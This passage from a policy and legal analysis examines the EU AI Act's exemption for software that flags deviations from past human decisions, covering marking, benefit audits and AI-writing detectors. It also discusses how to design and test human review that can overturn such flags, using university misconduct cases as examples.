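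The general ban on material influence is also hard to reconcile with a condition that allows the result to change. On the most plausible reading, the flag may prompt a second look, but the reviewer must find her own reason in the case itself for changing the result. The deployer decides how to organise such a review, while the provider must show that the system is designed for one.

### The teacher and the profiling rule

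Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. The European Commission explains that sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because an evaluation must involve some prediction, assessment or judgement.

Recital 53, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, gives software that looks for inconsistencies in a teacher's grading as an example of an exempt system. The teacher's grades are data about her work, and checking whether they have become inconsistent looks very much like evaluating her performance or reliability. If every such check counted as profiling, the exemption would not cover this example.

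The European Commission seems to distinguish between evaluating decisions and evaluating the person who made them:

| Example in the draft | What the software examines | Profiling? |
|---|---|---|
| Review of instructors' grades | Whether an instructor's grades depart from her earlier pattern | Not mentioned, and the system is exempt |
| Quality check of benefit decisions | Whether officials' decisions fit earlier ones, without evaluating staff | No |
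| Audit of past hiring | Anonymised decisions, with no assessment of identifiable people | Not mentioned, and the system is exempt |
| Check on recruiters | Deviations, together with the recruiters' personal characteristics | Yes |

A report that an examiner is severe and unreliable is about the examiner, unlike a flag on twelve marks that differ from earlier marks for the same answers, which is about those decisions. The deviation score described earlier is an average over all the scripts a marker has marked, and the software used it to pick out 34 of 400 markers. It is hard to see this as anything other than an evaluation of those 34 people's work.

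Flags on individual marks are easier to defend legally as checks on decisions. An average over hundreds of scripts is much more reliable evidence, but it is also much closer to a profile of the marker. Replacing her name with a number does not solve this problem if the board can still link the number to her.

The software may also profile students. The European Commission notes that AI systems in education often do, because they analyse or predict a learner's academic path. A deviation detector that predicts a candidate's biology mark from her marks in other subjects evaluates her academic performance. A provider that wants the exemption would be safer with a model that uses only the answer, even if its predictions are less accurate.

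Annex III also lists systems that monitor or evaluate workers' performance or behaviour. The European Commission interprets this to include the quality of their work, and to cover self-employed people as well as employees. An exam board that uses deviation scores to decide which examiners to hire again would therefore probably be using a high-risk employment system, even if the same software qualified for the exemption as a check on grades. The Commission does not consider a monitoring system high-risk if it supports workers in their tasks and alerts only them. Alerting only the examiner would protect her from surveillance, but her supervisor would not know which marks to review.

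### Five systems classified

| System | Use listed in Annex III? | Exemption available? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of finished marks | Yes, evaluating learning outcomes | Yes, under (c), if it does not profile anyone | Not high-risk |
| Tool that proposes marks | Yes, evaluating learning outcomes | No | High-risk |
| Detector of AI-written scripts | Probably not for homework; yes for live exam monitoring | Doubtful, because it judges a student's behaviour | Depends on where and when it is used |
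| Audit of past benefit decisions | Yes, evaluating eligibility for benefits | Yes, under (c), if it does not profile anyone | Not high-risk |
| Medical image reader | Not needed if it is high-risk as a product | No, if it is high-risk as a product | High-risk if it needs outside approval |

**A check of finished marks.** The European Commission gives the example of an instructor who has always given high grades for a certain assignment but suddenly gives low grades to a group that completed it the same way. The software flags the change, and a human assessor investigates and may adjust the grades. The system would lose the exemption if it changed the grades itself, so an exam board could not use this example to justify software that automatically scales every mark from a flagged examiner.

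**A tool that proposes marks** is high-risk if the marks count towards a final grade, even if a teacher approves each one. None of the conditions for exemption applies. The tool evaluates a specific piece of work, so the European Commission would not accept that it only prepares for an assessment, and giving a score is more than a narrow procedural task. Hiding the proposal until the teacher has entered her own mark would not make the tool exempt, because it would still propose a new assessment. By contrast, software that only averages grades a teacher has already given is exempt.

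**A detector of AI-written scripts.** Annex III lists the monitoring and detection of prohibited behaviour during tests. The European Commission excludes plagiarism checks on homework and essays from this category, because students write them unsupervised and the check happens after submission. It does not discuss detectors of AI-written text, but the same reasoning would also exclude a detector for coursework. This result is odd, because a student could lose a qualification over a false accusation. If the detector's score also helped determine her mark, the detector might instead count as evaluating learning outcomes.

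In a supervised exam, a detector that analyses keystrokes as candidates type clearly falls within the category. A detector that analyses their answers the next day is harder to classify, because the European Commission includes monitoring that does not happen in real time but also says the system must be intended for use during a controlled test.

Another of the Commission's examples makes the exemption look broader than it probably is. A supervisor suspects a candidate of cheating in an online exam and asks an AI system to confirm or reject the suspicion from the candidate's keystrokes and mouse movements. The Commission treats this as improving a completed human activity under (b). But the system uses personal data to judge an individual's behaviour, which fits the definition of profiling. Unless the final guidelines explain this discrepancy, providers should be wary of relying on the example.

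The European Commission considers the exemption suitable for software that audits past benefit decisions by looking for deviations in completed eligibility checks, as long as it doesn't propose outcomes for live cases or evaluate staff. A quality-control officer may decide, after proper review, that a discrepancy matters for a completed decision. A system that recommends to a case handler whether someone should get unemployment benefit is high-risk.

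Many real audits would fall between these two examples. If the software lists claimants who were probably overpaid, it is hard to describe it as comparing officials' decisions, because it is reassessing the claimants' eligibility and probably their economic situation too. The Commission expressly includes checks made after a preliminary decision, which can lead to people having to repay money. The agency should therefore expect such a list to make the system high-risk, even if it calls the project an audit.

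The European Commission distinguishes between systems that are high-risk because of EU product law and those that are high-risk because Annex III lists their use. The exemption applies only to the Annex III systems. Software that marks possible tumours in medical images can be a medical device. If it needs outside approval, it is high-risk however carefully a radiologist reviews its marks. If it doesn't, the provider still has to check Annex III, which includes emergency patient triage and decisions about eligibility for public healthcare.

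### What the provider must document and register

A provider that uses the exemption must write down its reasoning before putting the system on the market or into service. The European Commission expects the document to describe the intended purpose, why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which condition it meets and why, and why it does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in an EU database and show its reasoning to the authorities on request.

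None of these items measures how people respond to the system. The provider does not have to report a switch rate or show that reviewers can recognise a wrong flag. It also avoids the duties of a high-risk provider, including the technical documentation. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that this documentation includes a system's accuracy for particular groups of people. A school or agency that buys an exempt system may therefore have to ask for those figures in the contract.

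The European Commission encourages buyers to check the database. An entry shows that the provider has claimed the exemption, but an authority may not have examined the claim. A provider that believes its system falls outside Annex III does not need an exemption, so the system might not appear in the database.

### Purpose and actual influence

Laux and Ruschemeier criticised the exemption before the Commission published its draft. They argue that people can rely too much on a system even when it is only meant to support them. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help the people overseeing them remain aware of this tendency, known as automation bias. But the duty does not apply to an exempt system, so a provider can avoid it by claiming that the system only supports a human.

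The European Commission closes part of this gap by requiring a comprehensive review and rejecting the argument that any human involvement is enough. This improves on the word "proper", which the Act leaves undefined. But describing good review does not ensure that reviewers carry it out. In the experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, radiologists often abandoned a correct first reading after receiving wrong advice. Finishing the assessment first, as point (c) requires, is therefore weak protection against over-reliance.

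Laux and Ruschemeier also object that it is unclear how anyone could prove a system did not influence a human decision. They are probably right about single decisions. A randomised trial can show how much flags change decisions on average, but not whether a particular reviewer would have changed a particular mark without the flag.

The provider does not have to prove this, however, because the test concerns the system's intended purpose. The provider must classify the system before launch, when nobody has used it on real cases. A tool that proposes marks is therefore high-risk even if teachers ignore it, while a deviation detector may be exempt even if reviewers follow nearly every flag.

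One reason to base the test on purpose is that a provider can know before launch what it has designed a system to do, but not how every customer's staff will respond. If classification depended on the switch rate, the same software could also be high-risk in one office and exempt in the next, and its status could change as reviewers got used to it. But a test based on purpose gives providers an incentive to understate what their systems are meant to do.

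A supplier cannot rely on the description alone, though. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that, under the draft, a restriction in the terms of use is not enough if the product's presentation and marketing promote high-risk uses. A supplier that advertises fast automated grading could not avoid the rules with a contract term limiting the product to quality control.

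The European Commission also looks at actual practice in at least one of its examples. Its *Employment* describes a background-check tool whose output heavily influences which job applicants advance, although a human formally reviews them. It classifies the tool as high-risk and denies it the exemption because the tool profiles applicants. The example sets no maximum switch rate, but it suggests that evidence of heavy influence could count against a provider that claims its system only supports people.

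Laux and Ruschemeier's last objection is that providers assess themselves, with no authority checking their claims beforehand and no standard for verifying what the human reviewer does. In the draft, the European Commission points out that authorities can later evaluate a system's classification, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and penalize it for misclassifying the system to avoid them. This gives providers a reason to be careful, but students or claimants may already have received wrong decisions by the time an authority investigates. The draft makes the exemption harder to abuse, but it still allows a provider to introduce a system without any evidence of how it affects decisions.

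### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Deployers also have to consider Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A decision may still fall under this rule even if a human signs it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this issue in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated scores for lenders, who then decided whether to grant loans. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the court asked whether the lender's final decision depended decisively on the score. If it did, producing the score could already count as an automated decision, even though someone at the lender had the power to decide otherwise.

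This test is closer to the measurements in the previous section than the AI Act's exemption is. Under the AI Act, the provider states what the system is for, whereas the court looked at the whole process that led to a loan. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that even a high-risk system that meets the AI Act's human oversight requirements can produce an automated decision under Article 22. The same should apply to an exempt system, since the exemption does not change the GDPR.

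If a benefits agency uses an exempt deviation detector and its reviewers withdraw almost every award the software flags, a claimant could argue that the flag effectively decided her case. The agency's records would help settle this, although a low override rate would be inconclusive, as it was in the Polish job centres. A trial that hid some flags from reviewers would be better evidence of how strongly they rely on the software.

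An examiner may have a claim of her own. If an exam board automatically stops sending scripts to her after a deviation flag, the flag has led to both a decision about her work and a review of her students' marks. The board would have to consider Article 22 for both.

These rules may also change. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, has agreed its position on simplifying data protection rules. Organisations that rely on the SCHUFA judgment should check whether the final reform affects Article 22.

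### Dates and unfinished rules

The European Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. The consultation closed in July, and the Commission had not adopted the final guidelines by 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500. A provider can use the draft to plan, but should record which version it followed and repeat its classification when the final text appears. The unclear examples about profiling and exam supervision are most worth checking again.

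The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) still gave these dates on 3 December 2026. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, one standard, on quality management, had appeared by then, and the others for high-risk systems were still in development. However, Legal 500 notes that the new dates are fixed, so missing standards will not postpone them automatically.

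According to Legal 500, the high-risk rules will apply to systems already in use before these dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private exam company that introduces a tool for proposing marks in the summer of 2027 could therefore remain outside the rules for years. The rules could apply sooner if retraining the model on each year's marks counts as a significant change in design.

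Colorado's 2024 AI law contained a similar exemption for software that detects deviations from earlier decisions. Lawmakers postponed the law in 2025, so organisations there should check the current statute before relying on the exemption.

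## Organising a review that can overturn the output

Human review can look pointless when a system detects a pattern that people cannot perceive. To overturn an output for a good reason, a reviewer has to judge the evidence behind it. If she cannot perceive that evidence, she can only defer to the system or reject its output on a hunch.

People sensibly rely on instruments they cannot check by eye. A doctor cannot see the potassium in a tube of blood, but she can still overturn an alarming result. She knows that blood cells sometimes burst during sampling and release potassium, so she takes a second sample and checks the patient's heart rhythm. The laboratory also tests its analyser on samples of known concentration. Looking again at the same material achieves nothing when reviewers cannot perceive the pattern, but other checks are possible.

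Whether this reply works for a particular system depends on four conditions:

1. Someone has measured how often the output is wrong in similar cases, using answers that came from neither the system nor the assessors it learned from.
2. The output measures what the decision is about.
3. Another kind of evidence could contradict the output, and it does not go wrong for the same reasons.
4. The reviewer can get that evidence before she decides, and has the authority to act on it.

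A tumour flag on a scan can meet all four. Biopsies and later diagnoses show how often such flags are right, and a radiologist can order an ultrasound. A deviation flag on a benefit decision measures how far the decision differs from past ones, not whether the claimant is eligible. It can be a reason to reopen the file, but the reviewer then has to decide the claim from the claimant's documents.

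If a system has a good record but no other evidence exists, the argument against reviewing individual cases holds. The organisation should then admit that the software's output determines the decision, and put its effort into checking the software.

### When the reviewer sees the output

The most common proposal is to have the reviewer record her own judgement before she sees the output. This gave little protection in Pesapane and colleagues' experiment, where wrong advice shown after the radiologists' own reading misled them almost as often as wrong advice shown before it. Recording unaided judgements also takes time. If each took ten minutes, the 670 flagged scripts in the earlier example would need about 112 hours.

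Recording an assessor's judgement before she sees the output is worthwhile, because otherwise nobody can tell how often the output changed her mind. The record helps most when she has information about the case that the system lacks.

When to show an assessor the software's output depends on what she can do with it. If the software has found an extra sheet she hasn't read, she should be told while she is marking. If it responds to something she cannot perceive, seeing the flag early can only bias her reading of everything else, so she should see it after making her own judgement or not at all.

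Warnings are easier to add to a review than delays. The cadets in Kahn and colleagues' aircraft experiment switched less often when told that the adviser's testing was unfinished. A general warning can make people more cautious, but it does not help them recognise which outputs are wrong, so it may prevent good switches as well as bad ones. A count is more useful than a description such as "unreliable". Telling the reviewer that "of the last 100 flags like this one, 27 were right" gives them a reason to look for more evidence.

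Reasons for a flag help reviewers if they can check them. In Pesapane and colleagues' study, heat maps roughly halved how often participants followed wrong advice, but in Jabbour and colleagues' study they did not clearly help clinicians who used a biased model. When a pattern is imperceptible to people, the display should show which further test could confirm or contradict the flag.

An organisation can also make reviewers reflect by requiring a written reason. The Polish job centres required one only when a counsellor changed the software's profile, which made it easier to agree. A fairer rule would require a reason either way. Writing reasons for 670 flags would take about 22 hours at two minutes each. The Polish records do not show how much this rule would have changed the very low override rate. Tired reviewers may also paste the same sentence into every file.

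### Blind second readers and planted cases

A second reader who does not see the flag can provide the independent evidence that the first reviewer lacks. Suppose she re-marks the 670 flagged scripts, of which 180 have wrong marks. If she disagrees with 80% of the wrong marks and 10% of the sound ones, she will propose 193 changes, and 144 of them (75%) will be right. Only 27% of the flags were right, so her disagreement is much better evidence of a wrong mark than the flag is. This works because she can mark a script without perceiving the pattern, so it would not work for a scan on which no human reader can see the cancer.

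Article 14 of the AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately verify a biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions (reprinted in full in Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*). But two people who both know what the system concluded may make the same mistake.

A reader is not blind if she knows that every script in her queue was flagged. The exam board could mix in 670 unflagged scripts, but this would double the work. It would also show little about what the software misses, because only 20 of the 9,330 unflagged marks are wrong and a sample of 670 would contain one or two of them.

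The board has to plant unflagged errors to find out whether reviewers still notice them. The readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment found far fewer cancers when the AI had missed them, and planted errors could reveal a similar drop in a marking team. The board can also plant wrong flags to see whether reviewers reject them. It should use wrong flags sparingly, because in studies cited by Wang and Baiocchi, an algorithm's early mistakes made people sceptical of its later advice. Reviewers should know that some cases are planted, but not which ones, and no planted case should affect anyone's real result.

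### Time and authority to disagree

None of these designs helps a reviewer who has as little time as the Polish counsellors had. A manager can estimate the workload by multiplying the expected number of flags by the time a proper check takes. If the total exceeds the available hours, the organisation should raise the cut-off and accept that it will miss more cases, because otherwise reviewers will approve flags they have not examined.

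A reviewer's authority also depends on what happens when she disagrees with the output. Reviewers have an incentive to accept a flag if only rejecting it requires a supervisor's approval, or if their employer counts overrides against them. Organisations can remove both incentives by requiring the same approval for either decision and judging reviewers on whether independent evidence later supports their decisions.

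### What AI-writing detectors measure

Universities use AI-writing detectors in misconduct cases, where a student can lose a grade or a degree because of a wrong decision. The detectors calculate word probabilities and other statistics that markers cannot see by reading the essay.

In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) group AI-writing detectors into three families. Some measure how predictable the words are. Others compare several such measures, or the probabilities from different language models. The rest are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI writing. They tested 13 public detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers of English had written before ChatGPT existed, and the share wrongly labelled as AI ranged from 0% to 100%.

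A rate of 100% probably reflects a badly chosen cut-off, since the team used every tool in its standard configuration. The effect of editing is more informative. After a professional edited the same manuscripts, the false positive rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6% for the detector MAGE but rose from 19.9% to 27.3% for another, LastDE+. No AI had written either version, so both tools were responding to style. The data came from an editing company that employs one of the three researchers, and the tests did not include Turnitin, the commercial software that many universities use.

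Some commercial detectors make far fewer mistakes on old texts. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reports that the detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. With a sample of that size, the actual false-positive rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 200 false flags in 20,000 honest essays.

The bias against non-native writers may also have shrunk. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native speakers. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on applications to an American master's programme. It flagged almost no essays from the three admissions cycles before applicants could use ChatGPT, and its false-positive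 rate was no higher for international applicants. The 2023 figure should therefore not be applied to current tools, but one good result for GPTZero does not show that Turnitin is free of the bias.

Editing causes a bigger problem. Karr and colleagues had a language model either improve an existing abstract or write a new one from the article. For the papers from 2023 to 2025, the detectors flagged these shares:

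| Text | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract, AI use unknown | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Author's abstract, improved by AI | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| New abstract written by AI | 97.3% | 85.1% |

Suppose a student is known to have used AI, and is equally likely to have had it polish her draft or write the whole text. A flag from Pangram would raise the chance that AI wrote the whole text from 50% to 55%, and a flag from GPTZero would raise it to 64%. That is very weak evidence if the university allows polishing but forbids having AI write the whole text. Karr and colleagues describe their AI edits as light, but their prompt asked for better prose that sounded more human, so a student who only has AI correct her grammar may be less likely to be flagged. Students who want to cheat can use "humanizers", programs that rewrite text to evade detection. The detectors flagged fewer than 4% of the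 AI texts after one such program had rewritten them.

The disputes a review must handle also depend on how common AI use is. UTS's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) reports Turnitin's finding that 53.6% of Australian submissions contained some AI use and 10% were more than 80% AI-written. These figures are uncertain because they come from Turnitin's detector. If they were right, and GPTZero performed on essays as it did on abstracts, 10,000 essays would produce about 3,000 flags. Roughly 850 would fall on mostly AI-written essays, 2,100 on essays with less AI use, and, with a false-positive rate of 1%, fewer than 50 on essays written without AI. Most disputes would be about how the student used AI, and reviewers could not settle those from the score.

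### What markers can tell without a detector

Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each, half of them probably AI-written. Nobody knew for certain who had written the essays, so the researchers compared the officers' judgments with GPTZero's labels and found an AUC of 0.70. Of the essays the officers considered more likely AI than human, about 68% had an AI label. That share would fall to about one in five if only one essay in ten were AI-written.

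Other results range from chance to near-perfect accuracy. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such experiments, includes one in which trainee teachers classified 49.9% of student essays correctly. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes five people who regularly used language models for writing. By majority vote, they misjudged only one of 300 non-fiction articles, and paraphrasing did not fool them.

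Like a person's sex in retinal photographs, AI writing seems impossible for humans to detect until the right people try. Universities could train markers to detect it, but the results of five experts voting on articles don't reliably predict how well one lecturer would do with a pile of first-year essays.

Suspicion can also do harm without a detector. The master's programme did not screen essays with one, yet its admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were written with AI. The difference remained after Isley and colleagues adjusted for quality and for whether GPTZero had labelled the text as AI. If a university abandons its detector, markers may still quietly deduct marks from work they suspect, and students cannot contest a suspicion that nobody has recorded.

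### Accusations at two universities

Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025). The university called these figures substantially overstated but said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. If both the referral count and that share are right, it dismissed about 1,500. A panel can dismiss a true accusation for lack of proof or uphold a false one, so the number of dismissals doesn't show how many students were innocent.

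One nursing student waited six months for ACU to clear her. Her transcript was marked "results withheld" while she waited, and she believes this is why she missed out on a graduate job. ACU asked other students for their notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended.

ACU's *Turnitin Enhanced Similarity Report* told staff that the AI score could not be the only evidence for an allegation and that the integrity team would dismiss such cases. Turnitin gives a similar warning. The university told Bergin that it had followed its rule, but emails and documents she obtained indicate that it regularly relied on the AI report alone. These accounts conflict, but ACU's experience at least shows that a written rule is poor evidence of how staff review cases.

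Staffing may explain part of the failure. If a fair investigation took three hours, 6,000 referrals would occupy about eleven people full-time for a year. ACU announced in *Turnitin AI indicator tool* (2025) that it would switch the detector off from 17 March 2025, at first as a pilot.

At Adelphi University in New York, Turnitin gave an essay by Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, an AI score of 100%. Newby denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors that gave the essay a 0% chance of being AI-written. The academic integrity officer found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop, and the same officer then rejected his appeal. In January 2026 a New York judge annulled the finding in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026). The university had denied Newby an adviser and failed to consider his evidence, and his professor later wrote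 an email that undermined the accusation.

The court did not decide whether Newby had used AI or how reliable Turnitin is. Newsday reported that Adelphi argued the professor had also relied on the essay's content and on years of grading. The two favourable detector results deserved a reply, but they were weak evidence too, since a student can try several free detectors and submit only the favourable results. According to Dagens PS's *Skolan sade att jag AI-fuskade*, Newby's family spent more than $100,000 on the case, which few students could afford.

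### Drafts and oral examinations

Independent evidence has to come from how the student wrote the essay or what she knows about it. Drafts with a version history can show a text growing over several days. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside college AI cheating wars* (2026) reports that some American students now document every draft in case someone accuses them. Drafts are not proof, because a student could retype an AI text in stages. A student who kept none may not have expected to need them.

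References are easier to check, because a cited article either exists or doesn't. *AI and academic misconduct*, from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales, describes a case in which Turnitin flagged an essay that also appeared to contain invented references. The student blamed poor record-keeping and supplied earlier drafts and the correct sources, but the university still upheld the allegation. False references are much better evidence than a score because both sides can discuss them, although students were also getting references wrong through carelessness long before ChatGPT.

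An oral examination can sometimes settle whether a student wrote the work. In another OIA case, a student told the examiners that AI had helped write the dissertation, and the ombudsman rejected the later complaint. Without an admission, the examination tests whether the student understands the essay, which is related to whether they wrote it but not the same.

Suppose that 10% of students who wrote their own essays fail an oral examination, compared with 60% of students who did not. If the other evidence makes misconduct as likely as not, a fail raises the chance of misconduct to 86%. If the university waits so long that 30% of honest students fail, the same result raises it only to 67%. In a complaint that the OIA found justified, a student argued that a long delay before the oral examination had affected their recall.

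Panels can also misread answers. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes a non-native English-speaking student who told a panel about looking up synonyms on Google. The panel treated this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. The OIA partly upheld the complaint and found that the university had never considered whether its detector was less reliable for non-native speakers.

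Students can admit to using AI when they haven't. Black Enterprise's *LSU Community Is In Shambles Due To AI 'Cheating' Allegations* quotes a Louisiana State University student who said she had admitted using AI because an appeal would have delayed the grades she needed for a scholarship. A university that counts every admission as a correct flag will overestimate its detector's accuracy. Because wrongly accused students may not contest the accusation, the low number of complaints that the OIA reports in its *Casework note* is also weak evidence that few accusations are wrong.

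### What the accused person needs

To contest a flag, a student needs to know what she is accused of doing. A score of "98% AI-generated" could mean that there is a 98% chance AI wrote the essay, or that 98% of its sentences resemble AI writing. The university should tell her which it means, which tool and version produced the score, which passages it marked, and how often the tool is wrong on similar work. It should also name the rule she allegedly broke, since many students reasonably believe that a grammar program is allowed.

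She also needs the rest of the evidence and a prompt hearing, while she still remembers the essay and has her drafts. An adviser can help her decide what to submit. If a disability or language difficulty would affect her performance in an oral examination, the university should offer another way to test her knowledge. It should not withhold all her results over one disputed assignment, because the delay would penalise her before anyone has decided the case.

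The burden of proof should stay with the university. Newby's professor wrote that the system seemed to treat students as responsible by default unless they contested the claim again. A fair process would require the panel to identify evidence other than the score and explain why that evidence outweighs the student's. Someone who took no part in the original decision should hear the appeal.

European law may not guarantee such a review in detector cases. The AI Act gives people affected by high-risk systems a right to a meaningful explanation, as Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. But a detector for ordinary coursework probably falls outside the high-risk list, so students may have to rely on data protection law and the university's own rules.

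### Testing whether review works

Auditors often start with a checklist. Langer and colleagues give example items for Article 14, such as whether the reviewer knows about automation bias, whether she has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. Punzi and colleagues have built a longer set of guiding questions for recruitment software, covering the Act's requirements from risk management to cybersecurity. Such lists help auditors find missing safeguards. For example, an auditor can conclude without an experiment that review will fail if nobody has the authority to reject a flag.

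An organisation can complete a checklist and still approve every wrong output. Langer and colleagues warn that checklists can lead auditors to assume compliance without establishing that oversight is effective. ACU's rule against relying on the score alone, for example, would have passed a checklist. Langer and colleagues also point out that, without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one.

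The alternative that Langer and colleagues describe is to test whether reviewers detect wrong outputs and override them correctly. For a university, an auditor could recruit volunteers to write essays under supervision, some without AI and some with it. She would put 100 wrongly flagged essays and 100 correctly flagged ones through the normal process, with drafts and oral examinations but no real penalties. False flags may be too rare to collect, so she might have to attach some herself. Three universities might get these results:

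| University | Wrong flags overturned | Right flags overturned |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| B | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| C | 85 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

University A approves almost every flag. University B would look independent in an override log, but its panels do no better than chance. Only University C's reviewers distinguish wrong flags from right ones, and they still let 15 false accusations through. All three universities could have the same training, stop button and written policy.

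The auditor should then repeat the test, giving the panels only the essay and the flag. If University C's panels now do no better than University B's, their success depends on the drafts and oral examinations, and a panel that skips these to save time is not really reviewing the flag. Auditors can test reviews of medical flags in the same way, by comparing results with and without the extra scan.

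At three hours per case, testing 200 cases would take 600 hours, and Langer and colleagues acknowledge that results from one setting may not carry over to another. They suggest using a checklist first and adding an empirical test if the checklist results are unclear. For imperceptible patterns, waiting for unclear results would often mean testing too late, because University A's checklist results would look clear. It makes more sense to decide whether to test based on how much a wrong decision would harm the person and whether the reviewer can check the output herself.

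Some decisions, such as the mark for an unusual history essay, have no correct answer to test against. An auditor can still give similar panels the same essay with and without the algorithm's flag, and ask any panel that changes the mark to point to its reason in the essay. She can then find out whether the panel had any reason besides the flag, though not whether the new mark is right.
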